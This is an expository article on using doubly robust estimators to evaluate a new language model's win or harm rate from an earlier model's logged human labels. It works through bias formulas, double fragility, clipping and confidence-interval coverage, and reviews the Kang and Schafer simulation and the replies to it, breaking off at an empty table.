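# Doubly robust estimates of a new language model's quality from other models' logs, and when they mislead

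## Estimating a new model's value from another model's logs

Off-policy evaluation uses records of one way of acting to estimate how well another would perform. For language models, the records are responses that earlier models wrote and people's judgements of them. Developers use it to estimate how good or how safe a new model is before they pay people to judge its output. One of the standard tools is the doubly robust estimator, which combines a prediction of those judgements with a weighted correction from the old records. It is called doubly robust because the estimate is consistent (it approaches the true value as the data grow) if either the prediction or the weights are right.

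Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, the response that last year's model gave to each, and a human label on every response, such as whether it beat a competitor's response or whether it was harmful. The developer now has a new model and wants to know the average label its responses would receive. Human feedback is costly, and each round of training usually involves collecting more of it, so Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, asked whether feedback on one model's responses can be used to evaluate another. This need is common because models change quickly. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, observe that human annotations of earlier models may lag behind the newer models being evaluated.

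Much of the theory comes from settings where nobody can try out the new way of acting, such as a treatment rule that no hospital has yet adopted. The developer of a new language model, however, can simply run it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that generating text is cheap and grading it is expensive. The developer can therefore collect as many of the new model's responses as they like, but lacks labels for them.

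### The quantities involved

A *policy* π is a language model together with its system prompt and sampling settings. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Changing the system prompt or sampling temperature therefore creates a new policy, even if the underlying network stays the same. The *logging policy* π0 is the model, or mixture of models, that produced the stored responses. The *target policy* π is the new policy we want to evaluate.

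Each stored response has a label r. People disagree, so let q(x, y) stand for the mean label that response y to prompt x would receive from many of them. The *policy value* is the average of q over the prompts and over the target policy's responses to them:

V = E[ q(x, y) ], with x drawn from the prompts and y from π(· | x)

V is a win rate if r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a harm rate if r is 1 for a harmful response. In one test, Xiang and colleagues used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. They set r to 1 when a person preferred the candidate model's response, so V was the candidate's win rate against the pool of opponents in those comparisons.

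Two further ingredients go into the estimates. The *outcome model* q̂ predicts the label for a prompt and response. It may be a reward model (a network that developers train to predict human preferences) or an LLM judge (a language model with instructions to grade responses). The *importance weight* is a ratio of probabilities:

w(x, y) = π(y | x) / π0(y | x)

A response that the new model is twice as likely to write as the old one has a weight of 2 and counts double. This ratio can in principle be computed for language models because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for each, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. Landesberg and Narayan feed the stored response through both models, a procedure called teacher forcing, and take the exponential of the difference between the two log-probabilities. In practice the weight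 is often an estimate, ŵ, because the developer did not record the old model's probabilities or can reach the model only through an interface that hides them. Statisticians call q̂ and ŵ *nuisance models* because the estimate requires them but they are not of interest in themselves.

Weights can only rescale responses that are in the log. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) therefore makes the standard assumption that the logging policy gives some positive probability to everything the target policy might do. This yes-or-no condition is weak, because a response with a one-in-a-billion chance under the logging policy satisfies it but will almost certainly be missing from a log of 1,000 responses. In practice, what matters is *overlap*, the degree to which the logging policy produces the responses that the target policy produces.

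A common gauge of what poor overlap costs is the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. With n records, it equals n when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single weight comes to dominate. Kish introduced it in 1965 to express the precision lost to unequal weights, according to *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave researchers. It is a rule of thumb, and because the formula does not use the labels, it gives the same number whether they vary wildly or not at all. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue that its derivation relies on so many approximations that it is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation.

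These estimates also assume that nothing outside the record influenced both which model answered and how a person judged the answer. Logs from a product where users pick their own model can easily violate this assumption. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model with a reputation for it, and then rates its summaries generously. The labels in such a log partly reflect who chose the model. Exact text probabilities do not remove that bias, and an outcome model fitted to the same log has it too. Jin and Syrgkanis avoid the problem with a small experiment that assigns models at random.

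### Three estimators

Let the log hold n records, each with a prompt x, a response y and a label r, and let the developer draw N fresh, unlabelled responses y′ from the target policy on prompts x′ of the same kind. The *direct estimate* is the average prediction on the fresh responses:

V̂(direct) = (1/N) Σ q̂(x′, y′)

The direct method needs no probabilities, only samples from the new model, and its variance is low. Its accuracy depends entirely on how good the outcome model q̂ is on the new model's responses. Fitting q̂ to the log takes no account of the new model, so q̂ may be accurate on the kinds of text the old model wrote often and poor on the kinds the new model writes often.

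The *importance-weighted estimate* uses no predictions. It averages the logged labels after rescaling each record:

V̂(weighted) = (1/n) Σ ŵ r

With correct weights, the weighted estimate is unbiased no matter what determines the labels, but its variance can be high because a few records with large weights can decide the result. Wang describes the same properties in *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* and contrasts them with those of the direct estimate, which has low variance but often high bias.

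The *doubly robust estimate* starts from the direct estimate and adds the weighted average error of the outcome model on the logged responses:

V̂(DR) = (1/N) Σ q̂(x′, y′) + (1/n) Σ ŵ (r − q̂(x, y))

The first term is the judge's prediction for the new model. The second uses human labels to measure the judge's error on the old model's responses, giving the most weight to responses the new model would be likely to write. The formula reduces to the direct estimate when every weight is zero and to the weighted estimate when every prediction is zero, as Dudík and colleagues point out.

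Why does one correct part suffice? If q̂ is right, the errors r − q̂ average out to zero for every kind of response, and multiplying them by bad weights leaves them at zero. The other half of the guarantee is easier to see after moving the terms around, a step that Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, use for the same purpose in their review:

V̂(DR) = (1/n) Σ ŵ r + [ (1/N) Σ q̂(x′, y′) − (1/n) Σ ŵ q̂(x, y) ]

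The estimate is now the importance-weighted estimate plus the difference in brackets. If the weights are right, both terms in the brackets estimate the average prediction on the target policy's responses, so they cancel on average, however bad the predictions are.

Horvitz and Thompson proposed weighting survey data by inverse probabilities in 1952. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) notes that importance sampling rests on the same idea and that survey statisticians already had doubly robust estimators in the 1970s. The modern theory comes from work on missing data in the 1990s. *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models* (Bang and Robins, 2005) recounts that Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao proposed the estimator in 1994 and that Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins showed in 1999 that it is doubly robust. Bang and Robins favor the method because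 it gives the analyst "two chances" at a nearly correct answer, where other methods give one. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) brought it to contextual bandits, problems in which a system sees a context, picks an action and learns only that action's reward. A language model's log has this form, with the prompt as context and the response as action. It also presents a missing-data problem, in which the missing values are the labels on ungraded responses.

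### An example with two kinds of response

In a simple example, every response is either brief or detailed, and responses of the same kind are interchangeable. The label is 1 if a person preferred the response to a competitor's.

| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the old model's responses | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of the new model's responses | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| True mean label, q | 0.5 | 0.8 |
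| Right weight, w | 0.5 | 3 |
| Wrong outcome model, q̂ | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Wrong weight, ŵ | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The old model's win rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, which the developer can read from the log. The new model's is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, which the developer does not know. The correct weights, from the first two rows, are 0.4/0.8 for brief responses and 0.6/0.2 for detailed ones. With 800 brief and 200 detailed records, Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is 2,000, so the effective sample size is 500, half the number of records. If the old model had written detailed responses only 1% of the time, the ten detailed records would each have a weight of 60 and the effective sample size would be about 28.

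*Wrong outcome model, right weights.* The judge here has a taste for brevity. It predicts 0.7 for brief responses and 0.5 for detailed ones, so the direct estimate is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58. The same judge would give the old model 0.66, and a developer who trusted it would conclude that the new model is worse. The labels show its errors: it is 0.2 too generous to brief responses and 0.3 too harsh on detailed ones. The weighted average error is

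0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 3 × 0.3 = −0.08 + 0.18 = 0.10

and 0.58 + 0.10 = 0.68, the true value.

The weights in that sum are essential. Without them, the average error is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.10, because most of the logged responses are brief. The corrected estimate would then be 0.48. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few labels with many predictions. Xiang and colleagues show that the unweighted correction is biased whenever the outcome model's average error differs between the two policies.

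*Right outcome model, wrong weights.* Now let the judge predict 0.5 and 0.8 correctly, but suppose the developer believes that the old model wrote brief and detailed responses equally often. The weights come out as 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The importance-weighted estimate is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.512, far too low. The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct one, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, and adds

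0.8 × 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.2 × 0 = 0

which leaves it at 0.68, right again.

Even a developer who is sure of the weights has a reason to include an outcome model. Bhargava and colleagues note that the doubly robust estimate tends to have a lower variance than the weighted one when the errors r − q̂ vary less than the labels themselves. In this example, with 1,000 labelled records and a very large number of fresh responses, the weighted estimate with the right weights has a standard error of about 0.033. Adding the accurate judge brings it down to 0.018, and even the judge with the taste for brevity brings it down to 0.022. (Labelling 1,000 of the new model's own responses would give about 0.015.)

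Suppose both the judge and the weights are wrong, with the judge preferring brevity as before. The correction becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1.2 × 0.3 = −0.056, and the estimate is 0.58 − 0.056 = 0.524. The true value is 0.68, so the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.156, compared with 0.10 for the judge alone. It also puts the new model below the old one's 0.56, although the new model is much better. The correction would have helped with some other numbers, because the bias depends on the product of the two errors.

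In real systems, usually neither part is right. Dudík and colleagues wrote in 2011 that an accurate estimate of either part is rare in practice. Anyone who wants to use the method on a language model therefore needs to know how large the error can get when both parts are wrong, and whether the estimate is still more accurate than the judge's alone.

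## What the guarantee promises and where it stops

When both parts are wrong, the size of the error follows from a short calculation. Assume that the developer settled on q̂ and ŵ before using the log, for example by fitting them to other data. Write E₀ for an average over the prompts and the logging policy's responses, and Eπ for the same average over the target policy's responses. The fresh responses contribute Eπ[q̂] to the doubly robust estimate on average, and the correction contributes E₀[ŵ(q − q̂)], because the labels average out to q. Subtracting the true value, V = Eπ[q], leaves the bias:

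bias = Eπ[q̂ − q] + E₀[ŵ(q − q̂)]

The right weights turn an average over one policy into an average over the other: Eπ[f] = E₀[w f] for any quantity f. The first term is therefore −E₀[w(q − q̂)], and

bias = E₀[(ŵ − w)(q − q̂)]

Each kind of response contributes to the bias through the error in its weight times the error in its prediction. If either error is zero everywhere, the bias is zero, which is the double robustness property. For the earlier example with wrong weights and a judge that favors short responses, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−1.8) × 0.3 = −0.156, the same shortfall as before.

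An equivalent form averages over the target policy's responses:

bias = Eπ[(ŵ/w − 1)(q − q̂)]

The weight error is now relative, as in the analysis by Dudík and colleagues, which uses an additive error for the reward model and a multiplicative error for the logging probabilities. Two small errors usually do little harm because they are multiplied together. If every weight is within 10% of its right value and every prediction is within 0.05 of the true mean, the direct estimate can be off by as much as 0.05 and the doubly robust one by at most 0.005. The errors cause bias only if they fall on the same responses, so a judge that errs only where the weights are right causes none.

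*Double robustness*, a short blog post on statistics, argues that neither model has to be right, because the product of two modest biases can be negligible. This answers the objection that if all models are wrong, a method that needs one of two models to be right offers little. The post adds that people may know quite different things about the two parts. A developer might have exact text probabilities and a mediocre judge, or a good judge and only a rough idea of the old model's probabilities.

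### A rare response with a large weight

The relative error of a weight has no upper limit. Suppose the old model writes one type of response with probability 0.001 and the new model writes it with probability 0.02, so the right weight is 20. The developer estimates the old model's probability as 0.0002, which makes ŵ = 100. The outcome model predicts a mean label of 0.3 for this type, but the true mean is 0.5. Everything else is exactly right.

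The direct estimate is off by 0.02 × (−0.2) = −0.004. The correction adds 0.001 × 100 × 0.2 = 0.020, so the doubly robust estimate is off by +0.016. Its error is four times as large as that of the judge alone, and in the opposite direction. The estimated probability was off by only 0.0008, but dividing by it made the weight off by 80. Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, makes the general point that an accurate estimate of a probability does not guarantee an equally accurate estimate of its inverse.

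Overestimating the old model's probability by the same factor would have done almost no harm. If the developer had put it at 0.005, the weight would have been 4, and the doubly robust estimate would have been off by −0.0032, slightly less than the direct estimate. A weight that is too small leaves part of the judge's error uncorrected, but one that is too large can add an error many times the original.

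These figures are averages over many possible logs, and the estimate from a single log of 1,000 records will be quite different. The log has a 0.37 probability of containing no response of this type, in which case the estimate keeps the judge's error of −0.004. If it contains one, a label of 1 raises the estimate by 0.07 and a label of 0 lowers it by 0.03. This type of response alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.054, more than three times the bias.

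### When the correction makes the bias worse

Let D = E₀[w(q − q̂)] be the correction that would remove the direct estimate's bias, and let C = E₀[ŵ(q − q̂)] be the average correction that the doubly robust estimate applies. The direct estimate has bias −D and the doubly robust estimate has bias C − D. The correction therefore increases the size of the bias whenever C has the opposite sign to D or is more than twice D's size.

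In the rare-response example, C is five times D. For a single type of response, the correction makes the estimate worse exactly when the estimated weight is more than twice the right one. Keeping every weight below that limit prevents this if the judge errs in the same direction everywhere, but may not otherwise. In the earlier example with brief and detailed responses, neither weight was more than 1.6 times its right value, yet the correction was −0.056 when the direct estimate needed +0.10. The weights were too high for the brief responses, which the judge overrated, and too low for the detailed ones, which it underrated.

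The comparison with weighting alone has a similar structure. Waernbaum and Pazzagli (2017) studied it for treatment effects when both models are wrong, in *Model Misspecification and Bias for Inverse Probability Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators*. In the notation used here, the weighted estimate has bias A = E₀[(ŵ − w)q]. Let B = E₀[(ŵ − w)q̂] be the same quantity with predictions in place of true means, so that the doubly robust estimate has bias A − B. The doubly robust estimate has the smaller bias only if |B| < 2|A|. This condition is also sufficient if A and B have the same sign, so even a quite poor outcome model can reduce the bias.

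Many analysts divide the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by n, and this *normalised* estimate is harder to improve on. Its large-sample bias is the covariance between ŵ/w and q over the target policy's responses, divided by the average of ŵ/w. If the relative errors in the weights are uncorrelated with response quality, this bias is zero and an outcome model cannot reduce it. The closer the covariance is to zero, the more accurate the outcome model has to be to reduce the bias.

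The example with brief and detailed responses shows how the four methods can rank when both parts are wrong. The true value is 0.68.

| Method | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.580 | −0.100 |
| Weighted | 0.512 | −0.168 |
| Weighted, normalised | 0.582 | −0.098 |
| Doubly robust | 0.524 | −0.156 |

The doubly robust estimate does slightly better than plain weighting and worse than both of the others. It does better in Waernbaum and Pazzagli's main example, where the true effect is 5.94 and the biases are −0.16 for plain weighting, 0.05 for normalised weighting and −0.02 for the doubly robust estimate. The doubly robust estimate had the smallest large-sample bias in two of their three simulation designs, and normalised weighting had the smallest in the third. All three designs kept the treatment probabilities well away from zero and one, so none contained a weight like the 100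 above. Waernbaum and Pazzagli conclude that the doubly robust estimate will generally have the smaller bias, but that nothing guarantees it. They advise particular care with the weights, because errors in the weights enter the bias of every estimator they compared.

### Double fragility

A doubly robust estimate can also be worse than both of the simpler estimates. Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2026) call this *double fragility* in *Rescuing double robustness*. In the rearranged formula from earlier, the doubly robust estimate is the direct estimate plus the weighted one, minus a last term, (1/n) Σ ŵ q̂. When one part is right, the last term cancels the estimate that relies on the other part. When both parts are wrong, it cancels neither estimate, and the result need not lie between the two.

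Suppose the label marks harm instead, and the rare type of response still has a right weight of 20 and an estimated weight of 100. People would judge 10% of these responses harmful, and the judge predicts 50%. The type's true contribution to the new model's harm rate is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The direct estimate of that contribution is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010, and the weighted estimate is 0.001 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.010, so comparing the two would not reveal that both are wrong. The last term is 0.001 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.050, so the doubly robust estimate is 0.010 + 0.010 − 0.050 = −0.030. A contribution to a harm rate can't be negative, and the error is four times that of either simple estimate.

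Testa and colleagues observed something similar in data on 270 protein fragments from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. For several fragments, the doubly robust estimate of the disease's effect fell outside the range between the direct and weighted estimates. The true effects are unknown, so we can't tell from these data which estimate was closest. Testa and colleagues propose a version of the estimator that limits the last term.

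For labels between 0 and 1, a prediction can be off by at most 1, but a weight can be off by any factor. The product of the two errors can exceed the prediction error only if a weight is badly overestimated. "Both models are wrong" covers both this case and the harmless one where the weights are off by a few per cent.

### From consistency to a confidence interval

Double robustness guarantees consistency, but a valid 95% interval requires more. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is valid only if the bias is negligible next to the standard error, which normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A bias of one standard error lowers the coverage from 95% to 83%. If the log then grows to four times its size while the bias stays the same, the standard error halves, so the bias equals two standard errors and coverage falls to 48%. In Testa and colleagues' rerun of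 Kang and Schafer's simulation, coverage with both models wrong also fell as the data grew, from 92.2% with 200 records to 72.2% with 1,000.

*Pulling back the curtain* (2025), a guide for epidemiologists, separates consistency from a stronger property called *rate double robustness*. This property concerns the case where both models approach the truth as the data grow, and it describes how fast the product of their errors disappears. Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness*, give the standard requirement:

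(root-mean-square error of ŵ) × (root-mean-square error of q̂) must shrink faster than 1/√n

It is enough for each error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 records, 1/√n is 0.01 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1, so each model can be roughly ten times less accurate than the final estimate. Flexible machine-learning models can reach such rates if the functions they learn are smooth or simple enough. This tolerance for slow learning is an advantage over the direct estimate, whose bias shrinks only as fast as the error in q̂.

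The requirement fails if one model's error does not shrink as the log grows, as with a fixed LLM judge. The product of the two errors then shrinks only as fast as the other model's error. Even if that other model is simple and has the correct form, its error typically shrinks like 1/√n, so the bias can shrink at the same rate as the standard error. The estimate is then consistent, but its interval misses the true value too often.

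Exact weights avoid the problem because the weight error is then zero, so its product with the judge's error is zero whichever judge is used. An investigator in a randomised trial who knows the probability of each assignment has exact weights. So does a developer who has the exact probabilities from both language models and whose log meets the other assumptions.

Bonvini and colleagues prove that when neither of the doubly robust estimator's two component models is exact, no other estimator can achieve a better error rate without further assumptions. If we know only bounds on the two models' errors, then for every estimator there is some situation consistent with those bounds in which its error is at least of the order of their product, and the doubly robust estimator already achieves that rate. They also construct an estimator that gives valid intervals when one of the two models is wrong,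 but it relies on additional smoothness conditions.

### Standard errors need both models

Even an estimate with negligible bias can have the wrong standard error. Most software uses the influence-function method, which computes the standard error from the spread of the individual terms in the estimate, as if the analyst had known q̂ and ŵ from the start. When the analyst fits q̂ and ŵ to the log, the fitting adds sampling error that this method leaves out.

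The bias formula multiplies a small fitting error in q̂ by ŵ − w. If the weight model is right, this factor is close to zero and the fitting error has almost no effect. If the weight model is wrong, the factor stays large, and the fitting error adds an error to the estimate about as large as the standard error, which the usual standard error formula leaves out. The same applies to fitting errors in the weights when the outcome model is wrong.

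Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2024), in *Double Robust Variance Estimation with Parametric Working Models*, measured the effect in 5,000 simulated studies of 800 people each. They compared the usual standard error with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data and refits both models each time. These are their results for the standard doubly robust estimator in a setting where the treatment has no effect:

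| Models | Bias | Usual standard error ÷ true one | Coverage, usual | Coverage, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.1 | 0.97 | 94% | 95% |
| Outcome model wrong | 1.4 | 2.10 | 100% | 96% |
| Weight model wrong | 0.0 | 0.89 | 92% | 95% |
| Both wrong | 158.8 | 0.99 | 44% | 44% |

When only the outcome model was wrong, the usual standard error was more than twice as large as it should have been, which wastes the method's precision. When only the weight model was wrong, it was 11% too small. Having both models wrong did far more damage, because the intervals were centred on the wrong value even though the standard errors were almost exactly right. In a second setting, with a true effect of about −60, the bias from two wrong models was only −23.8 and coverage was still 92%, so the harm depends heavily on the case.

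Wu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is the Double-Robust Estimator for Causal Inference Not Doubly Robust*, offer a theory for these results, attributing the failure to a correlation between the terms of the estimate and the terms that determine the fitted weights. This correlation appears when the weight model is wrong. In their simulation, the usual method gave a standard error of 28.7 when the true one was 29.5. Fitting the models on one half of the data and evaluating on the other, then swapping the halves, gave 29.2 when the true one was 29.3. However, their derivation assumes that the outcome model is known and correct, so it does not cover cases where the analyst must fit that model too. For simple parametric models, the analyst can use the bootstrap or the *sandwich* formula, which accounts for fitting both models.

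A developer who uses a judge trained elsewhere and exact text probabilities fits nothing to the log, so the usual standard error leaves nothing out, even if the judge is poor. If the developer calibrates the judge on the logged labels or estimates the old model's probabilities from the log, the usual standard error omits the uncertainty from that fitting.

### What weak overlap does to t-statistics

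The previous results also assume that no small set of records dominates the estimate. A t-statistic is the estimate minus the true value, divided by the estimated standard error. The figure of 1.96 is right only if this ratio follows the normal curve over repeated samples. Very large weights can prevent that, because most samples contain too few of the heavily weighted records and give a standard error that is too small. An occasional sample contains more of them and gives a very different result.

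Dorn studies the problem for treatments that some people are very unlikely to receive, where the weight is one divided by the probability of treatment. A tail parameter γ limits how common such people are. The share whose probability is below p is at most proportional to p^(γ − 1), so a smaller γ allows more of them. The behaviour changes at γ = 2, which corresponds roughly to probabilities spread evenly between zero and one.

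If the tail index of the weights is above 2, their variance is finite. The doubly robust estimate can then keep its normal distribution and usual 1/√n accuracy, although the nuisance models may have to meet stricter accuracy conditions. If the index is below 2, the variance is infinite, and without some limit on the weights the t-statistic is not normal even if both nuisance models are exactly right. Khan and Tamer showed in 2010 that no estimator can guarantee 1/√n accuracy in this case.

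Weak overlap also makes it harder to fit the nuisance models accurately enough. If both models improve at the same rate, the error allowed in each shrinks from n^(−1/4) towards n^(−1/3) as γ falls from 2 towards 1. With 10,000 records, that is a change from 0.1 to about 0.05. Dorn proves that these rates are necessary as well as sufficient. An outcome model fitted to the log has few labelled records where the weights are largest, so the two models' errors tend to be large in the same regions. Even consistency becomes less certain, because the estimated probabilities can be accurate on average while a small share are so close to zero that the resulting weights ruin the estimate.

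Dorn's main result is that standard intervals for doubly robust estimates can remain valid below γ = 2 if the analyst *clips* the weights and raises the clipping limit as the data grow. Clipping replaces any weight above the limit with the limit itself. This introduces a bias that invalidates the interval for an ordinary weighted estimate, but in a doubly robust estimate the outcome model makes up for most of what the clipped weights miss. The limit has to be low enough to keep a few records from dominating and high enough that only a small share of responses depends on the outcome model alone. In the rare-response example, a limit of 10 would reduce the error from +0.016 to −0.002, even though 10 is only half the right weight.

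In Dorn's simulations with very weak overlap, clipped 95% intervals contained the true value 93.5% of the time with 10,000 observations and 95.3% with 100,000. In an earlier version of the paper, unclipped estimates had large errors and non-normal distributions, and tests based on clipped estimates rejected the true value somewhat too often with 1,000 or 10,000 observations.

A language model with a maximum response length can write only finitely many responses, so if the logging policy could produce all of them, the variance of the exact weights is finite. This helps little if the responses that account for most of the variance are too rare to appear in the log. Dorn's guarantee also requires both nuisance models to keep improving as the data grow. If the judge's error does not shrink, clipping can still reduce the estimate's variance, but part of the judge's error on the clipped responses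 remains as bias, which the standard error does not include.

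## The evidence from statistics, and the replies to it

The bias formula shows that a doubly robust estimate can be better or worse than the direct estimate when both parts are wrong, but not how often each happens. Statisticians have studied this mostly with simulations, where they know the true value because they chose how to generate the data. The best-known simulation, by Kang and Schafer, appeared in *Statistical Science* in 2007 with four comments by other researchers and a rejoinder.

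### A simulation with two nearly right models

An analyst wants the average outcome in a population but has outcomes for only about half of a sample. The people with recorded outcomes correspond to the labelled responses in a log, and the whole sample corresponds to the new model's responses. The weight for each person with a recorded outcome is one divided by that person's probability of having one.

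For every person, Kang and Schafer draw four independent numbers, z1 to z4, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These determine the outcome and the chance that the analyst sees it:

outcome = 210 + 27.4 z1 + 13.7 z2 + 13.7 z3 + 13.7 z4 + noise

log-odds of a recorded outcome = −z1 + 0.5 z2 − 0.25 z3 − 0.1 z4

The noise has a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 36 for the outcomes. People with a high z1 tend to have high outcomes, and their outcomes tend to be missing from the data. The true mean is 210, but the recorded outcomes average 200 and the missing ones 220.

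The analyst never sees z1 to z4, only four distorted versions of them:

x1 = exp(z1/2)

x2 = z2/(1 + exp(z1)) + 10

x3 = (z1 z3/25 + 0.6)³

x4 = (z2 + z4 + 20)²

A linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the probability would both be correct if they used the z's, but when they use the x's, both are wrong and still look sound. In one sample of 200, the wrong linear regression explained 81% of the variation in the outcome, and a plot of its errors showed little sign of a problem. Each wrong model's fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

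Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples at each of two sizes, 200 and 1,000 people, and tried every combination of right and wrong models. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it reflects both bias and variance.

| Method | Outcome model | Weight model | Bias, n = 200 | RMSE, n = 200 | Bias, n = 1,000 | RMSE, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (regression) | right | none | −0.08 | 2.48 | 0.00 | 1.17 |
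| Direct (regression) | wrong | none | −0.57 | 3.26 | −0.84 | 1.72 |
| Weighted, normalised | none | right | −0.27 | 3.86 | −0.01 | 1.81 |
| Weighted, normalised | none | wrong | 1.58 | 8.35 | 5.05 | 12.10 |
| Doubly robust | right | right | −0.08 | 2.48 | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | right | 0.25 | 3.28 | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| Doubly robust | right | wrong | −0.08 | 2.48 | −0.02 | 1.49 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | wrong | −5.12 | 12.96 | −21.03 | 157.21 |

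The doubly robust estimate has almost no bias at the larger sample size when either model is right, as guaranteed, but its error is about 90 times that of the wrong regression alone when both models are wrong.

The formula in the table is one of several ways to achieve double robustness. Another is to fit the regression with each record weighted by ŵ and then average its predictions. With both models wrong and 1,000 people, this *weighted regression* had a bias of −2.99 and an RMSE of 3.33. A third version sorts people into five groups by their estimated probability and adds the groups to the regression as predictors, which gave a bias of −1.49 and an RMSE of 2.10. A fourth adds the inverse of the estimated probability as a predictor, as Bang and Robins had done in their first simulation, and it gave a bias of −7,527 and an RMSE of about 230,000. None of these had a lower RMSE than the wrong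 regression alone, at 1.72. Kang and Schafer report that the correction tended to move the estimate in the wrong direction in every version, and they conclude that, in some settings at least, "two wrong models are not better than one."

### Why more data increased the error

The growth in error comes mainly from x1. As z1 goes from 0 to 2 to 4, x1 goes from 1 to 2.7 to 7.4, while the true log-odds of a recorded outcome fall by 2 at each step. The wrong model's log-odds fall in proportion to x1, so they fall 2.7 times as far on the second step as on the first. For people with a very high z1, the estimated probability is therefore much too small and the weight much too large. The wrong regression also overpredicts these people's outcomes, because its predictions rise with x1 while the outcomes rise only with z1. The doubly robust estimate multiplies these two errors, which are large on the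 same records.

Few people with a very high z1 have a recorded outcome. A sample of 200 often contains none of these extreme records, but a sample of 1,000 is more likely to. Each record counts for only 1/n of the average, but the weights grow faster than n, so an extreme record can matter more in a larger sample. For a fixed fitted model of this form, the estimated weight is roughly the exponential of an exponential in z1, which rises faster than the normal distribution falls. The average size of the correction is therefore infinite, and the estimate does not settle on a stable value as the sample grows.

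Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reran the simulation and traced the worst errors to single records. Two of their 1,000 large samples gave estimates of −2,213 and −175 when the true mean was 210. In the first, one person whose correct weight was 38.7 had an estimated weight of 17,068. Because weights are divided by the sample size of 1,000, the error in that person's prediction was multiplied by about 17 in the estimate, instead of about 0.04. In one of these two samples, regression alone gave 205.8.

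Removing both samples reduced the variance of the doubly robust estimate from 6,854 to 890. That is still about six times the variance with 200 people, so the two samples explain only part of the growth. In Kang and Schafer's results, the median error, which the worst samples hardly affect, also rose from 3.54 with 200 people to 5.32 with 1,000.

The RMSE of 157 is much less dependable. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, got 308 from the same design, and Robins and colleagues got 84. The median errors are much closer, at 5.32 for Kang and Schafer and 5.56 for Tan. Robins and colleagues point out that 1,000 repetitions are too few to measure the bias or variance of an estimate with such a long-tailed distribution.

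### Altered versions of the simulation

Robins and colleagues reply that Bang and Robins never recommended doubly robust estimates for this kind of problem. Robins and Wang had warned in 2000 that, when the weights vary greatly, such an estimate can be "markedly skew and highly variable" and that predictions alone may be preferable. Robins and colleagues also argue that regression did well by luck. It was fitted to the recorded half of the sample and had to extrapolate to people unlike them, which happened to work in this example. An analyst with real data and highly variable weights usually has too little information to tell whether the extrapolation has worked.

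To test this, they kept the same simulated people but swapped which outcomes were recorded and which were missing. With both models wrong and 1,000 people, regression now had a bias of 4.97 and an RMSE of 5.2. All five doubly robust estimates did better, with RMSEs between 3.0 and 3.4.

The swap also removes the extremely large weights. Outcomes are now rarely recorded for people with a very low z1. In that range x1 levels off towards zero, so the estimated probabilities cannot fall as fast. The unnormalised weighted estimate had a lower variance with the wrong weights (6.3) than with the right ones (8.5). With both models wrong, it also had a lower RMSE (2.5) than the doubly robust estimates, although with 200 people it did worse than all of them. The swapped version shows that regression can be outperformed, but it does not test doubly robust estimates against the kind of weight error that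 made them so inaccurate in the original.

Tan found another example by accident while replicating the original. Replacing z2 with z3 in the formula for x4 makes the wrong regression look even better, since its fitted values now correlate at 0.99 with the right ones, but its bias goes from −0.85 to 2.2. The standard doubly robust estimate still failed badly. Weighted regression had only 58% of the wrong regression's RMSE, and an estimator Tan had designed, which uses the data to set how heavily it relies on the predictions, did about as well.

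Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007), in *Comment*, suspected that the extreme weights came from using logistic regression to estimate the probabilities. They replaced it with a boosted model, which adds up many small step functions. This model is nearly flat at the edges of the data, so it rarely produces a spurious probability close to zero. With boosted weights, both the standard doubly robust estimate and weighted regression had an RMSE about 10% lower than regression alone. When they also added an interaction between z1 and z2 to the outcome, which the analyst's regression left out, the RMSE was about 40% lower than that of regression alone. With logistic weights, the standard estimate's RMSE in that version was 139 times that of regression.

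These are the RMSEs with both models wrong and 1,000 people:

| Version of the simulation | Regression | Standard doubly robust | Weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|
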